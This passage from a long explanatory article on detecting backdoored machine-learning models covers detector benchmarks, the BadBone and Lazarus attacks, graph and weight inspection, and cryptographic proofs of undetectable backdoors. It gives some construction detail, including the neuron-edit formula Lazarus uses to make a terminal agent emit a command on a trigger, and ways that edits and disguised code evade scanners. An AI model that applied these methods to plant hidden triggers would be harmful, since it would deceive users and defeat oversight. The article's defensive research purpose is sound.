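| Android malware detection, November 2023 | – | – | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classification, February 2024 | – | – | 0.71 |

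These results are mostly good, but they probably make trigger inversion look more reliable than it is. Reese and colleagues say it performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds, and their list mainly covers those rounds.

An AUC also doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which depends on where the owner sets the threshold. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.91 catches about 73% of backdoored models when the threshold is set to flag 10% of clean ones. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of clean models, it catches about a third of backdoored ones.

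The evaluators also tested image detectors from three consecutive rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on models from the other rounds. Many did much worse on these than on models from their own round. One team's December detectors did well on December's models but poorly on those from August and February. Another team improved with practice. Its August detectors did badly on the February models, but some of its February detectors did well on August's and reasonably on December's. Some detectors had memorised the practice models, scoring very well on those and poorly on the hidden ones from the same round. A model owner who buys a detector faces a harder problem, because nobody can say which round the attacker's model resembles.

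TrojAI did not test for backdoors built into a model's structure, such as injected branches. According to the final report, the evaluators hid backdoors only in the weights because they thought a buyer could fairly easily compare a model's structure with the published design. That looks optimistic, since most reviewers in a small study by Langford and colleagues overlooked the injected branch.

### Detectors from 2026

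Yu and colleagues report some of the best recent results, using their scanner DFBScanner. It caught 97.17% of more than 5,000 backdoored image classifiers and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model. The models covered 12 architectures and 20 kinds of trigger, and the backdoors came from poisoned data, manipulated training and flipped bits. On the same models, rival methods that need no data caught less than 64.1% of the backdoored ones, and those that need data caught less than 45.4%.

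DFBScanner reads the weights of a model's last layer instead of testing its behaviour, and looks for a class whose weights are unusual. This makes it fast, but it would miss DeepPayload's branch, which leaves the weights unchanged. Yu and colleagues built the collection of models themselves and chose the scanner's indicators by how well they worked in different settings, so a test on somebody else's models would be more convincing.

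Even at these rates, most alarms on a large hub would be false. Suppose a site scans 100,000 models, 100 of them backdoored. DFBScanner would flag about 97 of those and 949 clean ones, so about one flagged model in 11 would have a backdoor. The site would need a slower second test to tell which ones. Half the models in some TrojAI collections had backdoors, so a detector tested on them looks far more useful than it would be on a hub where tampering is rare.

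Arazzi and Nocera's method, LoRAcle, tests how easily a model learns to favour each class. For every class, the tester trains a small add-on to the existing weights and measures how much, and in which direction, the add-on has to change those weights. If a backdoor already leads to that class, the change should be small and point the same way as the existing weights. The tester does this once with clean pictures and once with artificial pictures generated from the model.

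The two versions agreed on the target class in 69.7% of 89 backdoored models, and when they agreed, they were right 98.4% of the time. When they disagreed, LoRAcle kept about two candidate classes, which included the true target 63.0% of the time. The attacker had poisoned 20% of the models' training data, and the test included no clean models. The figures therefore show how well LoRAcle finds the target class in a heavily poisoned model, but not how often it would wrongly flag a clean one.

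Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoored language models in February 2026. The Hacker News reports that it relies on three signs: a trigger phrase draws the model's attention and makes its output much less random; a backdoored model tends to reveal the examples used to train the backdoor into it; and approximate versions of the trigger often work too. The scanner extracts text that the model has memorised, scores suspicious phrases by these signs and lists the likeliest triggers. Microsoft claims a low false-alarm rate, but the article gives no figure. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model offered only as an online service. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, and Microsoft says it won't find every kind of backdoor.

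Fixed outputs may also explain why Purdue's detector scored a perfect AUC of 1.00 in a TrojAI round for language models, where each backdoor produced a fixed sentence. Reese and colleagues still call large language models an unsolved security problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract topic instead of a phrase.

### BadBone and the model that isn't finished yet

All these tests assume that the backdoor already works in the model the tester has. That is not true for BadBone, Yang and colleagues' attack on backbones, which are large pre-trained models that users download and adapt to their own tasks. Here the user adapts the backbone by prompt learning, as with the medical models, but the prompt is a border of pixels around every picture.

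The attacker doesn't know what border the user will train, so he trains one himself for a similar task. He keeps that border fixed and trains the backbone to return the target class when a picture has both the border and the trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. Then he trains a new border for the altered backbone and repeats the process. Two rounds take about 11.5 hours on one GPU. The trigger is a 10-by-10-pixel white square in a 224-by-224-pixel picture.

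After a user adapted the backbone to CIFAR-10, the trigger produced the target class between 97.6% and 98.9% of the time in the three models tested. It still worked 97.3% of the time on one of them when the user trained a patch instead of a border. The attacker has to guess roughly what the user's task will be. A backbone prepared with photographs of faces was only 11.5% accurate on clean pictures after it was adapted to CIFAR-10, and any user would notice that. The attack also depends on the user following the provider's advice on matching old labels to new ones.

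Before adaptation, the backbone put 0.10% of triggered pictures in the target class, the same as an untampered model. With 1,000 equally common classes, that is the share of pictures that really belong there. In the same check, Yang and colleagues report that the altered ResNet50 misclassified 24.16% of triggered pictures, exactly as many as the untampered one. That is harder to believe, because the altered model's reported accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen from 76.15% to 72.03%, an error rate of 27.97%. The trigger would have had to make the altered model more accurate. The backdoor may well be inactive at this stage, but the 24.16% figure is poor evidence for it.

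The four-point fall in accuracy on the 50,000 standard test pictures is far too large to be chance. If the attacker passed the file off as the original ResNet50, a user who compared its accuracy with the original's would have good reason to reject it.

The more elaborate detectors did worse. Yang and colleagues ran three of them on six altered models. The trigger makes the targeted versions assign pictures to one chosen class, while in the untargeted versions it shifts each picture to the next class in the list.

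| Model and attack | Neural Cleanse score (alarm above 2) | ABS verdict | MNTD classifiers that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, targeted | 1.13 | Clean | 1 of 50 |
| ResNet50, targeted | 1.37 | Clean | 1 of 50 |
| BiT-M-RN50, targeted | 1.03 | Clean | 49 of 50 |
| ResNet18, untargeted | 1.28 | Clean | 3 of 50 |
| ResNet50, untargeted | 1.37 | Clean | 20 of 50 |
| BiT-M-RN50, untargeted | 1.45 | Clean | 50 of 50 |

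Neural Cleanse and ABS failed to detect the backdoor in any of the six models. The untargeted models are a poor test of Neural Cleanse, because it searches for a patch that sends every picture to the same class, and their backdoors have no such class. The three targeted models are a fairer test. MNTD clearly flagged both BiT models, but the table includes no clean BiT models, and MNTD might have flagged those too.

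Yang and colleagues state that they ran these three detectors on the adapted models, in which the border was already present and the trigger would have worked. The misses therefore can't be explained by the detectors having examined the backbone while the backdoor was inactive, although Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* gives that explanation and Yang and colleagues suggest something similar. The detectors may have failed because the adapted models were easy to push into any class, so that the target's mask didn't stand out, but the published scores don't show the mask sizes.

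Help Net Security also notes that nobody has found this attack in a deployed system.

### Testing the system that will actually run

Testers should test the finished system, which is the adapted model, converted and compiled, on the device that will run it. A test of the downloaded backbone can't catch a wrong answer that appears only after adaptation. Similarly, a test before compilation can't catch a backdoor that compilation activates, and a test without the chip that HAMLOCK needs can't catch HAMLOCK. Testing the finished system still isn't enough to rule out tampering, since two detectors judged the adapted models in BadBone clean.

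The rule makes some tests harder. Trigger inversion, for example, needs gradients, but a finished device often returns only a label. A tester can run the inversion on the last version that still provides gradients, which for BadBone is the backbone with its border, and then test the device with the patterns it finds.

A tester who suspects a particular object, such as a pair of sunglasses at an airport gate or a yellow sticker on a road sign, does not need gradients. To test the sticker, the tester picks five signs from different classes that the system reads correctly, adds the sticker to each and has the system read them again. If the system normally misreads one sign in 20 and the errors are independent, the chance that it misreads all five is about one in three million. If it gives all five the same wrong label, ordinary error is an even less likely explanation. The sticker might be covering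 something important, so the tester should repeat the trial with a plain sticker of the same size in another colour.

This avoids the problem with random testing, where a single triggered error can go unnoticed among hundreds of ordinary ones. But the tester has to guess the trigger and, if the backdoor is class-specific, also try it on the right subject. Testing 20 suspicious objects on each of an office's 1,000 staff would mean trying 20,000 combinations.

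## What can inspection of the file, the graph and the weights find?

Testing a model's behaviour catches a backdoor only if someone finds the trigger, but inspection can work without it because the alteration may show in the model itself. Which checks an inspector can run depends on what they have. A file scanner needs only the download, a graph scanner needs a format that contains the graph, and the most sensitive comparisons need a trusted copy of the original model.

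### Instructions that run on loading

Loading a pickle file calls the Python functions named in it. A scanner reads the file's instructions without running them, collects the function names and checks them against a list. Ordinary model files call a few functions that rebuild arrays of numbers, so a call to a function that runs system commands stands out.

A scanner that uses a blocklist of functions known to be dangerous misses dangerous functions that aren't on the list. Using an allowlist of functions known to be harmless instead causes a false alarm whenever an untampered model uses a function that isn't listed.

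Protect AI's figures for Hugging Face count alarms, so they don't measure the rate of false alarms or misses. To measure those, someone would have to examine the flagged files to find out how many were harmless, and plant malicious files to count how many passed. There is independent evidence that scanners can miss one kind of attack. The antivirus programs on VirusTotal flagged none of DeepPayload's altered apps, because the attack changes no code.

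Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls malware scanning the first line of defence against code that runs when a model is loaded, but treats backdoors in the weights as a separate and subtler problem. Safetensors files can't hold such loading code, so a clean malware scan of one is very weak evidence that its weights contain no backdoor.

Injected branches also evade file scanners. Langford and colleagues assume a careful user who scans the downloaded weights, checks the architecture code for suspicious "if" statements and runs the model in an isolated environment. Their branches get past all three precautions because they consist of ordinary mathematical operations.

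### Paths, constants and switches in the graph

A graph scanner lists a model's operations and follows the connections between them from the input to the output. An injected branch can leave three signs:

- a path to the output that bypasses most of the main network
- a comparison between part of the input and a constant stored in the graph
- an operation near the output that selects one of two results, often by multiplying them by 0 or 1

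The branch that DeepPayload adds to a model has its own path through the graph. It compares its trigger detector's score with 0.5 and uses multiplication to select the answer. A detector made of logic gates doesn't need to store a picture of the trigger, but inspecting the graph may still reveal the separate path and the selection step.

Untampered models also contain all of these things. Skip connections bypass layers, object detectors compare scores with a threshold to discard weak candidates, and many models rescale the input with fixed numbers. Langford and colleagues show part of the graph of YOLOv5, a popular object detector, that looks much like a backdoor but is harmless. They suggest banning chains of operations that have no trainable weights, with exemptions for legitimate activation functions, such as Mish, that are built from such chains.

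A reviewer can narrow the search by considering which signals the branch can use. An attacker who writes the branch before training can use only the raw input, the final scores or the output of layers that the user never retrains. Langford and colleagues therefore advise following only those signals, up to the first trainable layer. This doesn't work for a branch added after training, because by then the attacker knows the weights and can use the output of any layer.

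Whether an inspector can see a branch also depends on the viewer. Torchviz draws only the components that have parameters, so it leaves out most of these branches. PyTorch's own list of a model's layers also omits the logic gates. Langford and colleagues recommend inspecting the compiled graph after all optimisation has finished, but they warn that an attacker can disguise a graph and that a branch may go unnoticed in a very large one.

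Palo Alto Networks sells a scanner that flags parallel paths in ONNX files, but its public description includes no miss rate or false-alarm rate. The company suggests viewing a flagged model in Netron, a free graph viewer, or contacting the publisher, so a person must still decide whether the path is harmless.

### Eleven developers and two chatbots

People are not very good at making that decision, at least when working from code and in a hurry. Langford and colleagues recruited 11 machine-learning practitioners from a university computer science department (five undergraduates, one graduate and five doctoral candidates), who read the model definitions in PyCharm, a standard code editor. The researchers had designed six branches to be hard to find.

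In the first part, nobody mentioned backdoors. Each participant saw five pairs of architectures, had a minute to read each one, and said which they preferred and why. One of the two architectures had a backdoor in 36 of the 55 comparisons, and participants preferred it in 12 of those (33%). Random choice would have given 50%, but the difference doesn't mean that participants sensed something wrong. They explained their choices by familiarity, simplicity and coding style, and the few who noticed the branch dismissed it. Such tastes can be strong, as all ten people who compared one pair of clean models chose the same one.

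In the second part, the researchers explained what an architectural backdoor was and gave participants two minutes per model to point out anything suspicious. There were 30 viewings of models with a branch and 25 of clean ones.

| Model with a branch | Viewings | Found the branch | Suspected something harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 | 4 |
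| SwinTransformer | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In total, participants found the branch in 11 of 30 viewings, which is the 37% that the paper reports. (Its text also gives 10 in 55, which includes the clean models, where there was nothing to find.) Eight of the 11 successes came from two models. On the other four, participants succeeded in three of 19 viewings.

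The branch in GoogLeNet read only the model's class scores, so it had no suspicious connection to the input. The one in SwinTransformer used Cyrillic and Coptic letters that look like an "x", so several different variables appeared to be the same one. The editor displayed a warning about unusual characters, but five of the six participants still missed the branch.

By the paper's count, 74% of the suspicions were wrong. Participants most often suspected a standard piece of code that downloads trained weights from a web link, followed by one that rescales the picture with fixed numbers. Neither was a backdoor, though a download link could deliver one. Participants suspected something in 10 of the 25 viewings of clean models.

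Langford and colleagues say their sample is too small for statistical conclusions and ask readers to treat the results as anecdotal. Even if all 30 viewings had been independent, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 54%. A specialist with a day and a graph viewer might do much better than a student with two minutes.

In January 2024, the researchers also gave the six tampered definitions to two chatbots, both now long out of date. When asked whether anything was suspicious, Google's Bard identified the backdoor in three of the six. GPT-3.5, then the free version of ChatGPT, pointed out only the disguised letters and suggested they might be a typing error. Only Bard outperformed humans, although the paper's summary says that language models did, and three out of six is not clearly better than the humans' 37%. Bard also often flagged harmless parts, and in a third test,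 where the question included a definition and an example of a backdoor, it twice refused to answer.

### Lazarus and the weights of an AI agent

Current language models can inspect weights as well as code. The best evidence comes from Lazarus, an attack that Microsoft published in November 2026. It targets AI agents, language models that run commands on a computer, so the false output is a command rather than a label. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) credits Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with discovering the central idea.

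The attacker looks for dormant neurons, which barely affect the model's ordinary predictions, in the last of the layers that process each token separately. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Each of these neurons has three lists of weights. Two of them, g and u, determine how strongly it responds to the layer's input h, and the third, d, determines which tokens it makes more likely:

response = silu(g·h) × (u·h), where silu(z) = z ÷ (1 + e^−z)

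Suppose the attacker sets g and u to the same values, chosen so that g·h is 6 when the trigger is in the text and −6 otherwise. The neuron's response is then about 36 with the trigger and 0.09 without it. The attacker points d towards the first token of the command. Each later token needs its own edited neuron, which responds once the model has written the previous token, so a command of seven tokens takes seven neurons.

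Zeng and colleagues used 23 recorded sessions to edit seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an open model for terminal work. The edited model predicted the whole command, a harmless test message, in at least 98.8% of sessions with the trigger and in none without it. On a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate with the trigger was 51.0% when they used 23 sessions for the edit and 83.7% when they used about 2,400. They mostly got these figures by checking predictions against recorded sessions instead of letting a triggered agent act freely.

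Benchmarks would not have exposed the edit. The clean Qwen model completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks and each edited version completed 37, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify such edits. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft's article gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. The research paper does give detection and false-alarm rates. Zeng and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 inspect one model at a time for up to two hours, with no original for comparison and no hint about the attack. They also built a statistical detector, based partly on signs that language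 models had identified.

| Inspector | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (72.8%) | 1 of 103 (1.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56.1%) | 2 of 103 (1.9%) |
| Statistical detector | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |

GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102 clean models, so it can flag a model as tampered with but can't confirm that a model is clean. Claude Opus 5.5 did declare models clean, including 47 of the edited ones.

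The statistical detector combines five signs. Three follow from the construction: g and u point in nearly the same direction, d points towards a single token, and d is unusually large. The other two compare the sizes of g, u and d with those of other neurons. One of these adds the logarithms of the sizes, so an attacker can't evade it by halving d and doubling u, which leaves both the neuron's effect and the sum unchanged. Using only the three construction signs, the detector caught 80.0% of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. Using only the two size signs, it caught 91.4% but wrongly flagged nearly a third of clean models.

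These rates probably overstate the detector's accuracy. All 114 edited models were variants of three originals, and the researchers split them at random between training and testing, so the detector was trained on close variants of the models it was tested on. Three false alarms in 31 clean models are also consistent with a true rate from 2% to 26%. On a hub with 100,000 models, 100 of them edited in this way, the detector would flag about 91 edited models and 9,700 clean ones at the measured rates. At GPT-6 Astra's rates, the figures would be 73 and 970.

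Kirkwood's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designed around it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one family of edits. They also found that on two of their three models, the attack still succeeded 77.8% to 97.9% of the time when it started from the neurons' original weights instead of the formula. Every edited model in the detector's test had started from the formula, so nobody knows how well the signs would work on those variants.

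Microsoft's earlier scanner for backdoored language models also works without the original model for comparison. One sign it checks for is that a trigger's words attend strongly to one another while the rest of the prompt pays them almost no attention, according to AI News. The scanner raised no false alarms in Microsoft's own test on 47 backdoored and 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

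### Hashes and signatures

An owner with a trusted original has much better options. The quickest is to compare the two files' cryptographic hashes, which are checksums designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same value. Changing a single bit of the file changes its hash, so the comparison detects an edit to one weight as reliably as a new branch in the graph.

The correct hash has to come from somewhere the attacker can't change. If it appears on the same web page as the model, someone who steals the publisher's password can replace both. To prevent this, the publisher can sign the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a tool for signing models this way.

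A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this file and that it hasn't changed since, but not that the model was clean when they signed it. The signature would be just as valid if the signer were the dishonest firm that supplied the road-sign network in BadNets, an honest publisher whose training data an attacker had poisoned, or a thief with a stolen key.

The signature also covers only the files the publisher included. Signed weights don't protect a user who downloads unsigned architecture code containing a malicious branch. Langford and colleagues argue that checks should extend to architectures and their components. Zeng and colleagues recommend a signed record of the model's origin, its earlier versions and each round of fine-tuning. They add that checks made when a model arrives don't detect later changes.

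### Comparing weights one neuron at a time

A hash can't reveal tampering when a model is supposed to differ from the original. Fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, so the hash won't match the original's whether or not the model has been tampered with. The owner has to look at how large the changes are and where they occur.

Suppose fine-tuning changed the weights of each neuron in a 12,000-neuron layer by about 1%, and an attacker then changed the weights of seven neurons by 300%. The average change rises only from 1% to about 1.17%, which looks like slightly heavier fine-tuning. But if the owner sorts the neurons by how much they changed, those seven are at the top of the list, each with a change about 300 times the usual size.

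Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends this comparison before deployment and after every update, because fine-tuning changes weights broadly while an implant makes large changes to a few. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, told the site that reliable detection requires the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe. This fits the paper's results, in which the detector missed about one edited model in 12 and flagged one clean model in 10. A detector with those error rates is useful for choosing which models to examine, but hardly reliable.

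The method should also expose other local edits, such as a handcrafted neuron or an overwritten strip of the network. It is much weaker against a backdoor trained into the model, because training spreads the changes over many weights, as legitimate fine-tuning does. It also depends on the publisher naming the right original and on that original being clean.

Quantisation is easier to check than fine-tuning because there is a known limit to how far rounding can move a weight. If a tool rounds every weight to the nearest 0.01, no weight should move by more than 0.005. A weight that changed from 0.753 to 0.81 needs another explanation. More elaborate methods adjust some weights to compensate for errors in others, so an inspector has to know which method the publisher used.

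### Checking a converted or compiled model

Conversion changes the file too, so the original's hash and signature no longer apply. The most direct check is for the owner to repeat the conversion from the trusted source on a clean machine, using the same version of the tool and the same settings, and compare the hash of the result with that of the supplied file. If the hashes match, the supplier added nothing to the tool's output.

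Honest builds don't always match. Some compilers time several ways of doing a calculation and keep the fastest, so two runs can produce different programs. The inspector then has to match each operation in the converted graph to one or more in the source and account for anything left over. This takes some arithmetic, because converters merge operations. For example, a source network may multiply an input by 2, subtract 1, divide by 1.5, multiply by 3 and add 0.5. A converter can replace all five steps with two:

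3 × (2x − 1) ÷ 1.5 + 0.5 = 4x − 1.5

The inspector should find a weight of 4 and a constant of −1.5, apart from small rounding errors. Merging explains why the converted graph has fewer operations than the source, but not why it would have a new path from the input or a comparison that the source lacks.

Many developers only run both versions on sample inputs and check that the outputs agree. This is a good way to find conversion errors, which tend to affect ordinary inputs. But it could easily miss a rare trigger, because agreement on 10,000 random inputs shows only, with 95% confidence, that the two versions disagree on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs of the same kind.

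Repeating the conversion also relies on a trustworthy tool. If the compiler itself adds the backdoor, as in *ImpNet*, both builds will contain it. Langford and colleagues compare the problem to Ken Thompson's 1984 argument that no amount of checking a program's code can rule out a backdoor in the compiler. Building the model with an unrelated compiler helps, because both suppliers would have to add the same backdoor for the two programs to give the same output on inputs containing the trigger. But the two compilers will produce different files, so the inspector will have to compare operations and outputs instead.

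A perfect match shows only that the conversion was faithful. HiddenLayer's branch survived two faithful conversions, and a model prepared for a particular compiler would also pass this check.

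## Can any test prove a model clean, and what limits the harm if none can?

No practical test can prove that an arbitrary model is clean. The checks described so far all miss some backdoors, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no better check can catch them all, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. The paper constructs a backdoor that works in any model and that nobody can find by querying the model. For a few simple kinds of network, it also constructs one that nobody can find even by reading the weights.

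### A trigger that only the attacker can make

In a simplified version of the first backdoor, adapted from the researchers' warm-up example, the attacker pairs up some of a picture's pixels and secretly chooses whether each pair's brightness values must add up to an odd or an even number. The backdoor activates only if every pair follows its rule.

| Pair | Brightness | Sum | Secret rule | Change needed |
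|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120, 87 | 207 | Odd | None |
| 2 | 45, 200 | 245 | Even | 200 becomes 201 |
| 3 | 66, 90 | 156 | Odd | 66 becomes 67 |

With three pairs, one picture in eight would trigger the backdoor by accident, compared with about one in a trillion with 40 pairs. Even with 40, the attacker would need to change at most 40 pixels by one brightness level each, which nobody would see.

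The weakness is that the model has to contain the rules, so anyone who reads it can learn them and make triggers too. Goldwasser and colleagues solve this with a digital signature. The attacker keeps a secret key that produces signatures and puts only the public key, which checks them, into the model. The input then has three parts: most of the picture w, the answer y that the attacker wants, and a signature σ hidden in small changes to some pixels. The altered model is

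f′(w, y, σ) = y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

f′(w, y, σ) = f(w, y, σ) otherwise

Anyone who found an input on which the two models differ would have forged a signature. No efficient search can do that, even if the tester can also query the clean original. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. These are called one-way functions, and most of cryptography also depends on their existence. Seeing triggered pictures doesn't help a tester make new ones, because each signature fits only one picture.

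However, this backdoor is an injected branch that the researchers made no effort to hide. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, note that someone who inspects the model can easily find the signature check. The trigger is also fragile because one wrong bit invalidates the signature, though Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that error-correcting codes would let the trigger survive some noise.

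### Rigged random numbers

The second backdoor has no branch. It applies to a training method called random Fourier features, which produces a network with one hidden layer. The weights of that layer are random numbers that nobody trains, and only the output weights wᵢ learn from data:

f(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ·cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the numbers in gᵢ from a bell curve, while a dishonest one draws them from a source rigged so that, for some secret key k, every gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then moves each cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. Suppose a lender's model has two cosines, 0.8 and −0.3, with output weights of 1 and 0.5. The total is 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65, and the model approves the loan. Adding k changes the total to −0.65, and the model refuses the loan.

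Telling the rigged random numbers from genuine ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use these problems to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers. The trainer can plant the backdoor while following the agreed method on the agreed data, so even a proof of correct training doesn't rule it out. To rule it out, the client would also have to supply the random numbers or verify where they came from.

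The theorem doesn't cover networks in which every layer is trained, as in most image classifiers, and it doesn't show that BadNets or a handcrafted neuron is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for one-layer networks with a more common kind of neuron, but the hidden weights in those networks are random too.

The backdoor also gives an attacker little that an ordinary adversarial example wouldn't, even though it is well hidden. Anyone who sees a picture with and without the trigger can get the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better than the key does.

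In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the backdoor using only two standard Python libraries. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models. A handful of tests can't confirm a claim about every efficient test, and the researchers did not try to reproduce the hardness proof, so the guarantee of undetectability still depends on the original theorem.

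### Closer to real networks

In three papers from 2026, researchers try to extend these results to deeper networks. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, alter the final layers of trained image classifiers. They add a faint pattern to a few columns of weights and cover it with random noise. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, and three trigger-inversion methods did little better than guessing.

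Their proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has the same kind of noise added, not with the original. Eggen and colleagues object that a clean model with this noise would not arise naturally. If the noise is visible, an owner could refuse any model that has unexplained noise in its weights. An owner with the original file would see at once that the weights had changed.

The accuracy figures raise another doubt. The backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 points less accurate than the originals, but under the proof's assumptions, the noisy clean models give the same answers as the originals. If that holds, a simple accuracy test would distinguish the clean models from the backdoored models that lost the most accuracy. Otherwise, one of the proof's conditions fails in practice.

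Eggen and colleagues' attack takes one of the directions that a network has already learned for telling two classes apart and strengthens it in the last layer. It worked on two common types of image classifier and survived five defences, including Neural Cleanse, unless the defence made the model unusable. They conjecture, but have not proved, that nobody can detect it, and they assume that the owner has no clean model for comparison.

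Bogdanov and colleagues prove that their tampering is undetectable even to a tester with unlimited computing power. The proof requires a first layer with random weights that training doesn't change, and this layer must reduce the input to fewer numbers. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. Someone with the secret key can change any input substantially while keeping the output almost the same, and nobody without the key can efficiently find such a pair of inputs. In a face recognition system built this way, that could produce a false match.

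The probability of telling the two models apart is small but not zero. For a layer that reduces n numbers to m, the bound on this probability is √(m/n), ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. That is about 10% for a layer that reduces 10,000 numbers to 100.

### When theory favours the defender

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that poisoned labels can't install a backdoor with the secrecy of a digital signature. If training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with 1,000 such examples can train another model the same way to recognise it. In tests on four language models, both attacker and defender succeeded when the secret was learnable and did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

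The defender still has to get the triggered examples, which usually come from attack exercises or from investigating a real attack. The result also doesn't cover edited weights, an injected branch or rigged random numbers.

Christiano and colleagues study how to decide whether one particular input is the trigger, which is an easier problem than judging a whole model. In their game, the trigger is chosen at random, and the attacker plants a backdoor that changes at most a share ε of the model's answers. The defender sees the whole model and the suspicious input.

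One defence is to have the suspect model label a batch of random inputs, train a new model on those labels and run the new model on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh batches and rejects the input if the new models' majority vote differs from the suspect model's label. If ε, the share of random inputs with altered answers, is one in a million, each batch would hold about 200,000 inputs, so at least four batches in five should contain no altered answer.

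This defence is reliable only if the backdoor is rare enough for the complexity of the model. The usual measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible combination. ε must be far below 1 divided by the VC dimension. A network with millions of weights can have a VC dimension in the millions, so the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers.

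The vote may also take too long to compute, though it is practical for families of models that can be learned efficiently. For general circuits, which large networks can imitate, Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defence exists if software can hide how a program works, as cryptographers expect. A real attacker may also choose the trigger deliberately rather than at random.

Small decision trees are easier to defend. If the inputs are random bits, only about one in a billion reaches a given answer 30 questions deep. A change that affects very few inputs has to involve a long path like this, so the defender can reject any input that takes one. But a lender's data are not random bits, so this guarantee doesn't apply directly to a loan model.

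### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes defences that make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. It compares them to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The simplest example is a program that adds numbers and is wrong on some inputs. Suppose it works with remainders after division by 100, and an attacker has made it give a false answer for 7 + 5. The user picks a random number, say 38, and asks for 7 + 38, which is 45, then 5 − 38, which is 67 after adding 100, and finally 45 + 67, which gives 12. The program never receives the question 7 + 5. Even if it is wrong on 15% of questions at random, all three answers are right about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this with many random numbers, the majority answer is almost certain to be correct.

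The same idea works for a model if the true answers nearly follow a suitable formula. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for linear and polynomial formulas and for some simple yes-or-no rules, including shallow decision trees. Nobody knows such a formula for photographs of road signs or tumours.

Averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of the input looks similar but is a weaker defense. It can defeat a trigger smaller than the noise, but a malicious trainer can corrupt the model's answers for everything near a chosen input, including its noisy copies.

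### Proving that a small trigger doesn't exist

Formal verification calculates what a model could do on a whole range of inputs, instead of trying them one at a time. Suppose a model scores "cat" five points above "dog" for a picture. If the verifier calculates that no pattern in a certain 3-by-3-pixel patch can change this difference by more than four points, no trigger in that patch can make the model answer "dog" for that picture.

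*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) combines such calculations with random sampling, because a backdoor need not work on every picture. For example, a trigger that works 90% of the time would work on all five randomly chosen pictures in 59% of cases. A model passes a trial if the verifier proves that no allowed trigger works on all five. A model with this backdoor could still pass, but only in 41% of trials, and it would pass ten independent trials in a row about once in 7,500 attempts.

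A proof that a model is clean applies only to triggers within a limit the tester sets, such as a maximum size. It also doesn't cover changes made during compilation if it was done on the model's computation graph. Childress and colleagues report that one class of verification tools stalls on models with billions of parameters.

A suspicious branch is easier to analyze than a whole model. A solver could quickly find the checkerboard that activates the logic-gate detector described earlier, but to activate the signature check, it would have to forge a signature. An owner with a clean definition of the network can remove the branch without finding its trigger.

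Each of these defences needs something that a person who has merely downloaded a model may not have.

| Defence | What the defender needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of correct training | An agreed method, agreed data and trusted random numbers | Suppliers who choose the method or data |
| Vote on each input (Christiano and colleagues) | The whole model, typical inputs and a family of models that is efficient to learn | Large networks in general |
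| Reconstructing the trigger (Kaneko) | The whole model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used | Tampering by any route except poisoned labels |
| Removal without detection (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) | Access to the model's answers, a task that follows a suitable formula and, in some versions, trusted labelled data | Tasks without such a formula |
| Formal verification | The whole model, typical inputs and a limit on the trigger | Bigger triggers, very large models and later changes |

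### A second model, and why its origin matters

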